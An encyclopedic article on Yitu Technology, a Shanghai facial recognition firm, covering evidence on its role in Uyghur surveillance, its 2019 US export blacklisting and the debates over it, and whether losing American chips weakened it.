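# Yitu Technology in US debates over export controls, surveillance and AI

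## Yitu's police business and the evidence on Uyghur surveillance, 2012 to 2019

Yitu Technology is an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai that makes facial recognition software, much of it for Chinese police. Leo Zhu and Lin Chenxi founded it in 2012, after Zhu had earned a doctorate in statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then worked at MIT. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Yitu on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. In December 2021 the US Treasury added an investment ban. Both departments gave essentially the same reason: surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose home is Xinjiang, in north-western China.

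People who argue about export controls, or about what investors should have known, usually cite Yitu together with its rivals SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Chinese press calls the four the "AI dragons". The public evidence about them is very uneven, which is a reason not to treat them as one firm, even though they grew in the same years by selling to the same kind of customer. The evidence on Yitu is thinner than the company's place on the American lists would suggest.

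Yitu's technology was good. In 2017 the company won a face recognition contest organised by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and it did well in tests by the US standards agency NIST up to its blacklisting, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu wins Shanghai government contract and considers IPO on city’s new exchange*. In August 2019 the Chinese government named it to an AI "national team" of companies that were to compete with the United States. The team also included Huawei, Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision.

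Yitu's main police product is Dragonfly Eye, a platform that matches faces from cameras against official photographs. By 2017 it had access to 1.8 billion photographs of Chinese nationals and visitors in a government database. More than 20 provincial security departments and more than 150 municipal systems used it, according to a newspaper article cited in Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies’ AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities*. These customers show that policing was a core business for Yitu. In its first three months on the Shanghai Metro, Dragonfly Eye helped police catch 567 suspects, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the platform was, because it came without a count of mistaken stops.

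### How a police face search works

A program called a detector first finds and crops the faces in a camera frame. Other software rotates and scales each crop to put the eyes and mouth in standard positions. A neural network then converts the crop into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people so that pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. The software compares faces using only the distance between their lists, and the individual numbers don't represent features such as a nose or an eyebrow.

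The police database holds one such list for every photograph on file, along with a name and an identity number. In a one-to-many search, the computer compares the new face with every face in the database. It often does this by calculating the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when both pictures show the same person. It then ranks the results and drops those below the operator's threshold. For a live alarm, the database is a watch list, such as a list of wanted suspects. When a passer-by scores above the threshold, an officer receives the match with the place and time.

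The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every *m* comparisons, a search through *N* faces yields about *N*/*m* false matches. At one error in a million, a respectable rate, a search through 1.8 billion photographs would produce about 1,800 false matches. Live alarms therefore need short lists, and huge databases are more useful to an investigator who can check the best few candidates by eye.

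An ethnicity classifier takes a face and returns a score for each label its makers chose, such as "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur". Unlike face search, it needs no database of names, so it can be used on anyone. Companies often sell ethnicity classification as an extra on a face recognition product, but Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report to the unofficial Uyghur Tribunal, stressed that it takes separate work, because somebody has to collect thousands of Uyghur faces and label them by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours. A company therefore would not create a Uyghur classifier by accident while building a face search engine.

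The human rights charge centres on the ethnicity alarm because it makes ancestry itself the reason for police attention. A watch list may be abusive too, but it contains specific people chosen by an official, while the alarm also picks out people on whom the police have no file. Officers can also store the ethnicity label with the image and search for it later. Healy cites a SenseTime patent application that gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard.

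Errors make it worse. IPVM, the US surveillance technology research and media organisation where Healy works, found that draft Chinese government guidelines from 2017 required only 70% accuracy. If that means the software correctly classifies 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of everyone else, then in a city where one passer-by in a thousand is Uyghur, it would flag about 300 in every thousand as Uyghur, nearly all of them wrongly.

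Chinese identity records include a person's ethnicity, so an ordinary one-to-many search that returns an identity can return the ethnicity too. A firm that never built a Uyghur classifier could therefore still have supplied a system that police used to track Uyghurs. Yitu, however, has mostly been accused more narrowly of helping to build software that picks out Uyghurs by their appearance.

### The evidence on Yitu

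The Xinjiang authorities have arbitrarily detained between 1 million and 1.8 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and others since 2017, according to estimates in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the U.S. Treasury Department press release that announced the 2021 investment ban. The authorities also covered the region with cameras and police kiosks and collected biometric data. China's government denies any abuse and describes the camps as vocational training.

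The case against Yitu begins with Paul Mozur's New York Times report of April 2019, *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*. Mozur reported that police were using face recognition to single out Uyghurs well outside Xinjiang, in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou, and that one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month, as Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) summarised it. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019) quotes his finding that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, which he based on procurement papers. Mozur named Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision among the companies behind the technology.

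The report is strong evidence that the practice existed, since police forces wrote down what they wanted to buy. It is weaker evidence of Yitu's part in it. A tender that specifies a Uyghur label doesn't show which company delivered it. That would take a contract, a manual or a test result, and no such document naming Yitu has become public.

The US Treasury wrote in 2021 that Yitu had been involved in developing face recognition that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs" and had become part of China's camera networks. The press release cites no documents, and the same four words appear in Mozur's article from two years earlier. The Treasury may have had intelligence that it did not publish. It may also have been repeating the newspaper, in which case the two best-known pieces of evidence against Yitu come from the same source. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they should probably not count the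 Treasury's statement as independent confirmation.

As a third piece of evidence, IPVM researchers found in 2021 that surveillance companies had helped the authorities write technical standards for police cameras, and that Yitu had co-authored one, GA/T1756-2020, according to Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. The standard, which the authorities passed in November 2020, sorts faces by skin colour into white, black, yellow, brown and other. This is closer to documentary evidence than anything else on Yitu. It ties the company to a police project for classifying people by appearance, even after the American blacklisting.

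It still falls short of a Uyghur detector. Skin colour is a poor way to tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, and the list of co-authors does not show who wrote which clause. *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*, by Asher-Schapiro, reports that Dahua, another camera maker IPVM named, denied any involvement in the part of a standard that mentions ethnic groups. Experts Asher-Schapiro interviewed were also unsure how widely such systems were used, if at all. One of them, Greg Walton of the Canadian think-tank SecDev, thought the standards showed what the government hoped to collect. IPVM replies that suppliers treat even the "recommended" features as compulsory.

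Healy's August 2021 report reviewed the evidence on Uyghur detection company by company, after IPVM had spent years searching patents, software manuals and product pages. It covers eleven firms, from Huawei and Alibaba to much smaller ones, but not Yitu. Yitu's absence deserves some weight, because the specialists best placed to document the charge had documented it for many of its competitors. It does not clear Yitu, however, because IPVM found many of its documents when companies were careless with their own websites, and a more careful company would leave less to find.

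After the October 2019 blacklisting, Yitu told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting*) that it was "strongly opposed" to the decision and had always "aimed at building a safer, healthier and more convenient world". It told Caixin (*Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist*, 2019) only that it would stay in communication with the US government. Neither reply, as quoted, mentions Uyghurs, Xinjiang or ethnicity classification. Megvii, by contrast, complained in the same week that Washington had acted "without any evidence". Yitu's vague replies don't amount to an admission, since a company hoping to get off a blacklist has reasons to keep quiet, but they contain no specific denial of the accusation either.

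### Sales abroad

The Treasury's other complaint, that Yitu had opened an overseas office to sell surveillance technology to foreign police, is easy to confirm. Yitu opened its first international office in Singapore in January 2018 to run regional sales and marketing, and it exhibited at the Milipol security fair there the next year, as Shephard Media's *Milipol Asia 2019* (2019) reported. At a Kuala Lumpur security show in April 2018, it showed smart glasses, a path-tracking system and a drone with face recognition, according to the New Straits Times (2018).

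The best-known sale was to Malaysia that same month, and most retellings overstate it. The buyer was Auxiliary Force Sdn Bhd, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* describes as a unit of the Royal Malaysia Police. *Malaysian Auxiliary Police Adopts Facial Recognition Body Cameras*, a news report from the time, describes it as a private company within the police cooperative that supplies guards to clients such as property developers. The deal covered 67 body cameras. *Face forward* (Azmi, 2018) noted that they were offline, with live recognition planned for later versions. The state was still involved, because the Royal Malaysia Police supplied the database of persons of interest.

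Yitu's Malaysian deal was a small export of police face search technology. It did not involve ethnicity, so it adds no support to the allegation about Uyghur surveillance.

### Megvii and SenseNets

The Megvii case shows what good evidence looks like. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (December 2020) published a report that Huawei had marked confidential and then left on its own website. The report, dated January 8, 2018, described a joint test in which Huawei provided the servers, storage and cameras and Megvii provided the face recognition software, all running on Nvidia chips. Huawei checked dozens of "basic functions", including a Uyghur alert. Megvii's software passed that test and another for sorting faces by ethnicity.

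The test report does not mention any place where police had installed the system, and Huawei said it had never been used in the real world. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. The function still existed and worked well enough to pass the test. Healy also describes a Megvii patent application from June 2019 that has "Uyghur" as one of its output labels.

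The evidence on SenseNets, a subsidiary of the surveillance company NetPosa, differs because it shows a system in use on people in Xinjiang, where the detentions were happening. In early 2019 a security researcher found a SenseNets database open on the internet. The Treasury says the database combined face recognition, GPS positions and sensitive personal details, and that SenseNets was at one point tracking more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang.

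The Uyghur alarm finding concerns Megvii and Huawei, and the finding about 2.5 million tracked people concerns SenseNets, but writers on Chinese surveillance sometimes apply both to the whole industry. Yitu had its own partnership with Huawei, and the two launched a joint face recognition product in March 2018, weeks after the Megvii test. It would be reasonable to suspect that Huawei ran a similar checklist on Yitu's software, and to look for a report of such a test, but nobody has produced one. Nor has anyone shown a Yitu database of people in Xinjiang.

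### Why police orders matter to the firms

Yitu sold into a market where some government projects required Uyghur detection. In November 2019 IPVM listed 12 such projects, from the Gansu provincial police in January 2018 to an armed police unit in Qingdao in October 2019, but could not tell from the project documents who supplied the software. Healy traces the demand higher up, to a 2017 Ministry of Public Security draft standard that included a "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" field.

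In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied how police contracts affect the companies that win them. They collected the public security contracts of China's face recognition firms, graded them by how much surveillance video the purchasing agency could gather, and compared firms' software output before and after a contract. Firms that won data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those that won data-poor ones. The likely reason is that a company can reuse what it learns from police video, and the algorithms it trains on it, in products for banks or shops.

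*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same economists and Andrew Kao, matched contracts to records of local unrest. Local governments bought more face recognition after protests, the purchases reduced later unrest, and the contracted firms became more innovative and more likely to export. Yitu's path from Chinese police contracts to an office in Singapore fits that pattern. The results explain why a face recognition company would want police work, including work with a Uyghur requirement, but because they are averages across an industry, they cannot show that any one company took on such work.

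Police demand for Uyghur detection outlasted the sanctions. Nordot carried a report from the German outlet Table.Media on tenders from Shanghai, Zhejiang and Chengdu, the latest a 2023 document from the police of Shanghai's Xuhui district. Turkistan Press' *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* (2024) includes an IPVM summary of the resulting system. According to the summary, the system involves 14 police stations, thousands of cameras and an expected 25.9 million face captures a day, and "Uyghur" is the only ethnicity the software labels. Yitu has its headquarters in Xuhui, but neither account names a supplier, and the location alone does not show that Yitu had a contract. No comparable document seems to have surfaced on what police forces were buying from Yitu in 2025 and 2026.

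## The October 2019 export blacklisting and the arguments over it

On October 7, 2019, six months after Mozur's report, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The listing took effect on October 9. Some later press accounts wrongly date Yitu's listing to 2018 or 2020. The legal text is *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight were technology companies: Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin Science and Technology.

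The Bureau wrote that all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It said the police were "engaging in" this conduct and the companies were "enabling" it, but drew no other distinction among them. The notice doesn't describe what Yitu sold, to whom or when. It lists only a name and a Shanghai office address for Yitu, while the entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin also include addresses in Xinjiang. That difference proves little, since a company can sell to Xinjiang from Shanghai. But Mozur's reporting on Yitu and its rivals, the best-known press evidence, was mainly about police elsewhere in China, so it doesn't quite match the Bureau's charge about Xinjiang.

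The legal bar is also fairly low. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau published no such facts about Yitu, and the law did not require it to invite comments first. The listing is good evidence that officials believed Yitu met this standard, but outsiders can't use it to check their reasons.

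### What a listing does

The seller is responsible for getting a licence. For example, a company that wants to sell Yitu a server for training face recognition networks must first apply to the Bureau if the server is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technology. This is true even for a model that the company could ship to most Chinese customers without a licence. The same requirement applies to a foreign company re-exporting the server from a third country and to a distributor transferring it within China. It applies whether Yitu is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, and the exceptions that often let exporters skip a licence are not available.

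Officials would then review the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse it unless the seller persuaded them otherwise. The Bureau made two exceptions for this group, neither of which covers servers for face recognition. It reviews case by case a short list of items, mostly equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people against chemical and biological agents, along with some related consumer and medical goods. In July 2020, because of the pandemic, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) extended case-by-case review to items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease.

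Many dealings with blacklisted companies remained legal. Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, an article about SenseTime's first months on the list, pointed out that Americans could still invest in the company and buy its products. The same was true of Yitu before the Treasury's investment ban, because the Entity List only controls what goes to a listed company. Elegant (2019), in *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist*, therefore overstated the restriction in writing that US firms could not trade with listed companies without an exemption. Some foreign-made products with little American content also fell outside the rules.

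The committee can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a listed company may ask for removal in writing, and the decision is final within the agency.

### Three aims that people run together

People who argue about whether the listing worked often have different goals in mind. The goal in the official text is to end American complicity. The Bureau wrote that licence checks would help it keep American items out of activities contrary to US foreign policy. Secretary Wilbur Ross, announcing the decision for the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019), also presented it as a way to control what American technology is used for. By this standard, the listing would fully succeed if American goods stopped reaching Yitu's police products, even if Yitu replaced every American chip with a Chinese one and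 carried on as before.

Changing conduct is a much more ambitious goal. In the same week, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials and called on Beijing to end its campaign in Xinjiang and release the people it had arbitrarily detained, in a statement quoted by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington. Success would mean that Beijing met those demands and that Yitu gave up any work on ethnicity classification or turned away police customers who asked for it.

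The listing was a poor way to put that kind of pressure on a company. The notice did not identify a product or contract that Yitu should drop, and it set no conditions for removal. A single department could also keep Yitu on the list however much the company changed. Later events also give little reason to think the listing worked. The skin-colour standard that Yitu co-authored came out after the listing, although its drafting may have begun earlier, and police tenders for Uyghur detection continued.

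Some people also expected the listing to slow China's progress in AI, an aim the notice does not mention. Tai Ming Cheung, who directs an institute on global conflict at the University of California, San Diego, told Hawkins that the United States was keen to limit Chinese AI because whoever gets ahead gains a first-mover advantage. By this standard, the listing succeeds if it leaves Yitu and its peers weaker than they would have been without it, regardless of what they do about Uyghurs. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw a drawback even by this standard, since cutting ties could leave Washington knowing less about what China can do.

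These aims can require opposite decisions. If Yitu dropped its police business, officials who wanted to change its conduct should take it off the list, while officials who wanted to hold back Chinese AI should keep it on. If Yitu prospered using Chinese chips, the listing would meet the complicity aim but not the rivalry aim. A claim that the listing "worked" or "failed" is therefore hard to assess until the person making it says which aim they mean.

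### Was it overdue, or symbolic?

Uyghur campaigners mostly welcomed the step. Ziba Murat, a Uyghur American who had not heard from her mother in Xinjiang since 2018, told Hawkins that it was "overdue" because American companies should have no part in violating anyone's human rights. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called it the most concrete response to the crisis so far. Her organisation later joined a court brief with Global Labor Justice - International Labor Rights Forum supporting the government's power to make such listings.

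Otkur Arslan, a Uyghur activist in the Netherlands, disagreed, calling sanctions on companies such as SenseTime "symbolic at best" because other companies supplied the same technology and nothing in Xinjiang had improved. This is a strong objection if the aim is to change conduct, and the later police tenders support it.

Murat's argument can still hold, though, because someone who refuses to supply an abuser has stopped taking part in the abuse, even if the abuser finds another supplier. But this defence works only if American goods stop reaching the listed companies, and analysts told Hawkins that some were still getting through via loopholes and resellers.

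### Was it the right list?

Other critics objected to using an export blacklist for this purpose. Analysts told Hawkins the listing was an unprecedented use of a list designed to protect national security. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie thought it was the first time the Bureau had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules. The objection has some force even for people who care about Uyghurs. If officials can stretch the list to cover any foreign policy goal, companies have less idea how to stay off it, and Beijing can more easily dismiss each listing as politics.

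The best reply is that Congress had already stated, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, that the United States should use export controls to carry out its foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

A Xinjiang spinning mill tested this reply in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022). Commerce had listed the mill in July 2020 over forced labour, which the mill denied. Its lawyers argued that the section of the Act requiring Commerce to keep a list refers only to threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and foreign military programmes. Human rights appear in a separate passage, so in their view Commerce could not list anyone on that ground. The judges disagreed, reasoning that another section lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the Act and that nothing in the Act forbids human rights listings. The mill's lawyers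 also conceded that Commerce could probably have set up a separate list for human rights abusers, which made the dispute look rather narrow.

Congress has shielded most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the mill had to show that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit on its powers. The judges held only that the mill was unlikely to show this, and they did not have to decide whether Commerce's reading of the Act was the best one. They also rejected the mill's complaint that Commerce had given too few specific facts, which suggests that a similar lawsuit by Yitu would have little chance.

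### Were human rights a cover?

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang denied any abuses in Xinjiang and told reporters to "stay tuned" for retaliation, according to Fortune's *China Tells U.S. to ‘Stay Tuned’ for Retaliation* (2019). The next day he said that China had lodged a formal protest and that Washington was using human rights "as a cover", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2019* (2019).

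Matt Sheehan, who wrote *The Transpacific Experiment*, told Hawkins that people in China saw the listing as an attempt to undercut leading Chinese firms "with a gesture to human rights". He was describing their view and did not necessarily share it. The view was easier to believe because high-level trade talks were days away and Washington had already listed Huawei and several Chinese supercomputer companies that year. Elegant reported that the Commerce Department said the announcement had nothing to do with the talks.

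The rest of the list is stronger evidence against this charge than Commerce's denial. Officials who only wanted to hold back Chinese AI would have had no reason to include 20 Xinjiang police bodies, or to add a maker of hair accessories the following July. Mixed motives are still quite possible, because listing three leading face recognition companies served both purposes. But even a bad motive in Washington would not be evidence about what Yitu sold to the police.

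Megvii's protest was more specific than Yitu's. The company told Elegant that about 1% of its 2018 revenue had come from projects in Xinjiang, and none in the first half of 2019. These figures are relevant to a charge about Xinjiang, but not to the reports of Uyghur detection in other provinces, and even a small contract can greatly affect the people the technology is used on. No comparable figure from Yitu seems to be public.

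### Later human rights listings

The October 2019 decision became a precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) announced in May 2020 that it would add nine more organisations over Xinjiang, and the rule took effect in June. They included NetPosa, SenseNets and CloudWalk, which was the last of the four "AI dragons" to be listed. Eleven more followed in July, nine over forced labour and two over genetic analysis used to further repression in Xinjiang.

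In July 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce listed another 14 Chinese organisations over Xinjiang. Its announcement, *Commerce Department Adds 34 Entities to the Entity List*, also covered suppliers to China's military and companies that had helped send American goods to Iran. Announcing human rights and military listings together makes it harder for outsiders to tell which aim a particular listing serves.

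The Bureau wrote human rights into the criteria for listing in March 2023. In the rule, published in the Federal Register (2023), it described this as confirming a longstanding position and cited notices from 2012 and 2014. Those notices used the narrower phrase "export control violations involving abuse of human rights", which could mean that somebody had to break the export rules first. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Commerce had listed nobody for human rights abuses before October 2019, so the listing of Yitu and the other 27 was the first real use of the power, even if officials had claimed it earlier.

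The same 2023 rule added Nicaragua's national police and companies that supplied Burma's military. The closest parallel to Yitu is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 announcement, *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024). Two of the eight were Russian suppliers of facial recognition that their government used against peaceful protesters. Another was a Chinese organisation accused of enabling surveillance of Uyghurs and of the general population. The Russian cases weaken the claim that human rights are only a pretext for holding back Chinese AI, because Commerce applied the same reasoning to facial recognition suppliers in another country.

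### The list in late 2026

Yitu still appears to be on the Entity List. The July 2020 change for infectious disease items seems to be the latest revision of its entry, and there is no sign that the committee has voted to remove the company.

The larger change came in September 2025, when the Bureau issued its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company that listed organisations own by 50% or more. The Bureau adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 25% each would be enough (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Before the rule, an unlisted subsidiary could generally buy American goods for itself, as long as it did not pass them to its listed parent.

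The rule was in force for about six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Washington suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and China in return suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China matched this by extending relief for certain American organisations on its own blacklist by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

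This bargain gives Beijing's complaint about motives more support than it had in 2019, because Washington has now given up part of the Entity List's reach in exchange for commercial concessions. But the bargain did not remove Yitu's own listing, and the Affiliates Rule covers far more than human rights cases. The effect on Yitu depends on how it is organised. Its entry names one company and no subsidiaries, so while the suspension lasts, a separate company that Yitu owns would not need Entity List licences for its own purchases unless the Bureau had listed it too.

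## Whether losing American chips weakened Yitu, 2019 to 2026

A face recognition company needs chips to train its neural networks and to run the finished networks on new images, which is called inference. Training on huge numbers of photographs keeps a group of powerful processors busy for days or weeks. Inference on a single face takes very little computing, but a city with thousands of cameras captures faces all day, so the customer has to buy servers as well as software.

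Servers brought in about two-thirds of Yitu's sales in 2019, according to a summary of its listing prospectus by Momentum Asia, a newsletter on Asia's technology business. Graphics chips from the American company Nvidia were the usual processors for both AI research and servers. The export blacklisting could therefore slow Yitu's research and leave it with less to sell.

### Ways round the listing

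Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, an analyst Hawkins interviewed in 2020, thought some listed companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad, while others had stockpiled graphics chips because they expected to be listed. Xu Bing, a SenseTime board member, told her that SenseTime had been preparing for sanctions for some time and had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", but the company wouldn't say how long the reserve would last.

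This reporting concerned SenseTime. Yitu had the same motive to stockpile chips and the same warning, since Washington had listed Huawei five months earlier, but Hawkins gives no evidence that Yitu did. A stockpile also helps only temporarily, because the chips age while competitors buy newer ones.

The third way was legal and relied on the de minimis rule, which exempts a foreign-made product from US export controls if its controlled American content stays below a set share of its value, usually 25% for China. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC make them, so a seller could argue that the American share was below that limit. Doug Fuller of City University of Hong Kong called this a "very large loophole".

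Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to sell Yitu a server for $20,000, and no other export rule covers it. If the controlled American parts in it are worth $4,800, or 24% of the value, the manufacturer can ship it without a licence. If they are worth $5,200, or 26%, the manufacturer needs a licence that officials would normally refuse. Because the rule measures the American share of the value and not what the server can do, the manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by adding $2,000 of Korean memory. That would raise the server's value to $22,000 and cut the American share to 23.6%, and Yitu would get a slightly better server with the same American processors.

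### Yitu's own chip

Yitu also had its own chip, QuestCore, which it launched in May 2019, five months before the blacklisting. *Dozens of AI Companies Launch AI Chips To Win In The Future* (Shang, 2019) reports that Yitu began the work in July 2017, so QuestCore was not a response to the blacklisting, though it turned out to be useful preparation. SHINE's *AI chip with world-class algorithm launched* reported that Yitu's chief executive, Leo Zhu, presented the chip at the launch as a rival to Nvidia's products.

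Yitu developed its QuestCore chip jointly with ThinkForce, a chip design start-up, according to Huanqiu's *创新故事:“求索”芯片亮相上海* (2019). Yitu, Sequoia Capital China and other investors had put 450 million yuan into ThinkForce, according to Clarke's *Chinese AI startup preps accelerator IC samples*. The engineers built the chip for inference and tuned it to Yitu's own algorithms. It could perform up to 15 trillion operations a second and drew at most 20 watts. At the launch, a server the size of a laptop analysed video from 200 cameras at once. Yitu, which designed the demonstration, said the server did the work of eight Nvidia P4 servers on a fifth of the energy, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI start-up launches groundbreaking chip* (2019).

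Yitu sold its QuestCore chip only inside its own servers, as Fu (2020) explained in *China's 'AI Tiger' Yitu Technology and Its Semiconductor Ambitions*. This gave Yitu a plausible replacement for Nvidia chips in running face searches in the field before it needed one. Fu describes the servers as meant for training too, but a chip tuned for running finished vision networks is poorly suited to training new ones, so Yitu's researchers probably still wanted American processors.

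Whether QuestCore freed Yitu from foreign suppliers depends on who manufactured it. Yitu's chief innovation officer, Lu Hao, told reporters that the chip was "100 percent designed and manufactured in China" but did not name the factory. ThinkForce had not disclosed its manufacturing process either.

Evidence about the rest of the industry makes Lu's claim look doubtful. *China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade* (Gullett and Bleykhman, 2020), a review for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated that TSMC made about 70% of AI chips, and found none whose makers said they came from a factory in mainland China. New America's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* reported that all of China's leading AI chip companies had signed up with TSMC. Lu may have counted Taiwan as part of China, as Beijing does, or QuestCore may have been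 an exception.

Replacing American chips moved Yitu's dependence to the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A Taiwanese foundry can stop work if Washington objects. Gullett and Bleykhman pointed out that mainland foundries such as SMIC relied on equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The design work also had an American link, since ThinkForce had partnered with Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, according to EDACafe's *AI Chip Maker ThinkForce Raises RMB 450 Million*.

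In April 2021 Commerce added Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, to the Entity List. Within a week the Taiwanese firm Alchip, which handled Phytium's production, suspended all of it, even though Phytium had provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue the year before, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Nobody has reported a similar stoppage for Yitu's QuestCore chip, but Yitu had no obvious protection against one.

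### What Yitu's accounts show

Yitu's prospectus is the only detailed public source on its finances, and it covers only nine months after the blacklisting. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from Momentum Asia, Fu's article on the chip and Fu's *Yitu IPO on Track* (2020).

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68.7 | 304.3 | 716.8 | about 380 |
| Net loss | 1,168.5 | 1,168.4 | 3,647.1 | about 1,300 |
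| Part of the loss from revaluing preferred shares | 982.7 | 545.2 | 2,619.0 | 936.2 |
| Rest of the loss | 185.8 | 623.2 | 1,028.1 | about 360 |

Most of Yitu's large net losses from 2017 to 2019 did not involve money leaving the company. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which can give them a claim on the company that its accounts treat as a debt. When a new funding round values the company more highly, the debt grows, and accountants record the increase as a loss. This revaluation accounted for 84% of Yitu's loss in 2017, 47% in 2018 and 72% in 2019. The 2019 loss was therefore so large partly because investors thought the company was worth more.

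The last row is the better guide to the business, and it still shows large losses. In 2019 Yitu lost over a billion yuan on revenue of about 717 million, and spent 657 million on research and development. For the first half of 2020, *Facial Recognition Firm Yitu Steps Closer to STAR Market Listing* (Bao, 2020) gives a loss of 450 million yuan, while Momentum Asia gives 1.3 billion. Bao's figure probably leaves out the revaluation and some smaller items.

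Yitu's revenue figures are not enough to tell whether losing American chips slowed its growth. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2018 and more than doubled in 2019. Doubling the figure for the first half of 2020 gives about 760 million yuan for the year, only 6% more than in 2019. But those six months were the worst of the pandemic in China, which could also explain a slowdown. Companies that sell to governments also often book much of their revenue late in the year, so doubling the first-half figure may understate the full-year total.

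Customers outside China provided about 15% of Yitu's revenue in 2019 and about 40% in the first half of 2020. Yitu earned more abroad in those six months, around 150 million yuan, than in all of 2019. One of its largest customers was the Salim Group, an Indonesian conglomerate. The public sector's share of revenue fell from 90% to 58%. So the blacklisting did not close foreign markets to Yitu, at least at first, and the company still had enough hardware to fill the orders. In their reviews of the prospectus, neither Fu nor Momentum Asia attributes any lost sales to the Entity List.

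### The failed Shanghai listing

In November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Yitu's application to join its STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Yitu hoped to raise 7.51 billion yuan, more than ten times its 2019 revenue, partly to develop more chips. It withdrew the application on June 30, 2021. *AI firm Yitu considers shifting initial public offering to Hong Kong*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, says the withdrawal followed a long review in which regulators had not approved the application. It adds that Yitu might try Hong Kong instead, at a valuation of about $4 billion.

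Wu, in *US-blacklisted AI company Yitu files for Shanghai IPO*, blamed the American blacklisting for the trouble China's AI companies were having in raising money on public markets. That makes some sense, since in 2021 both a buyer of Yitu's shares and a regulator deciding whether it was fit to list had to wonder whether the company could keep getting chips.

But two companies that Washington had not blacklisted with Yitu also withdrew their applications to list on the STAR Market in February 2021. Unisound, a voice recognition company, withdrew while the regulator was tightening a simplified vetting process that may have let in unqualified companies, according to Caixin's *Voice Recognition Specialist Goes Silent on STAR Market IPO* (2021). Caixin's *Flexible-Screen Maker Royole Withdraws STAR Market IPO* (2021) reported that Royole withdrew over unresolved problems with its shareholders.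 Both companies were losing money, like Yitu. SenseTime went on the Entity List on the same day as Yitu but still listed in Hong Kong.

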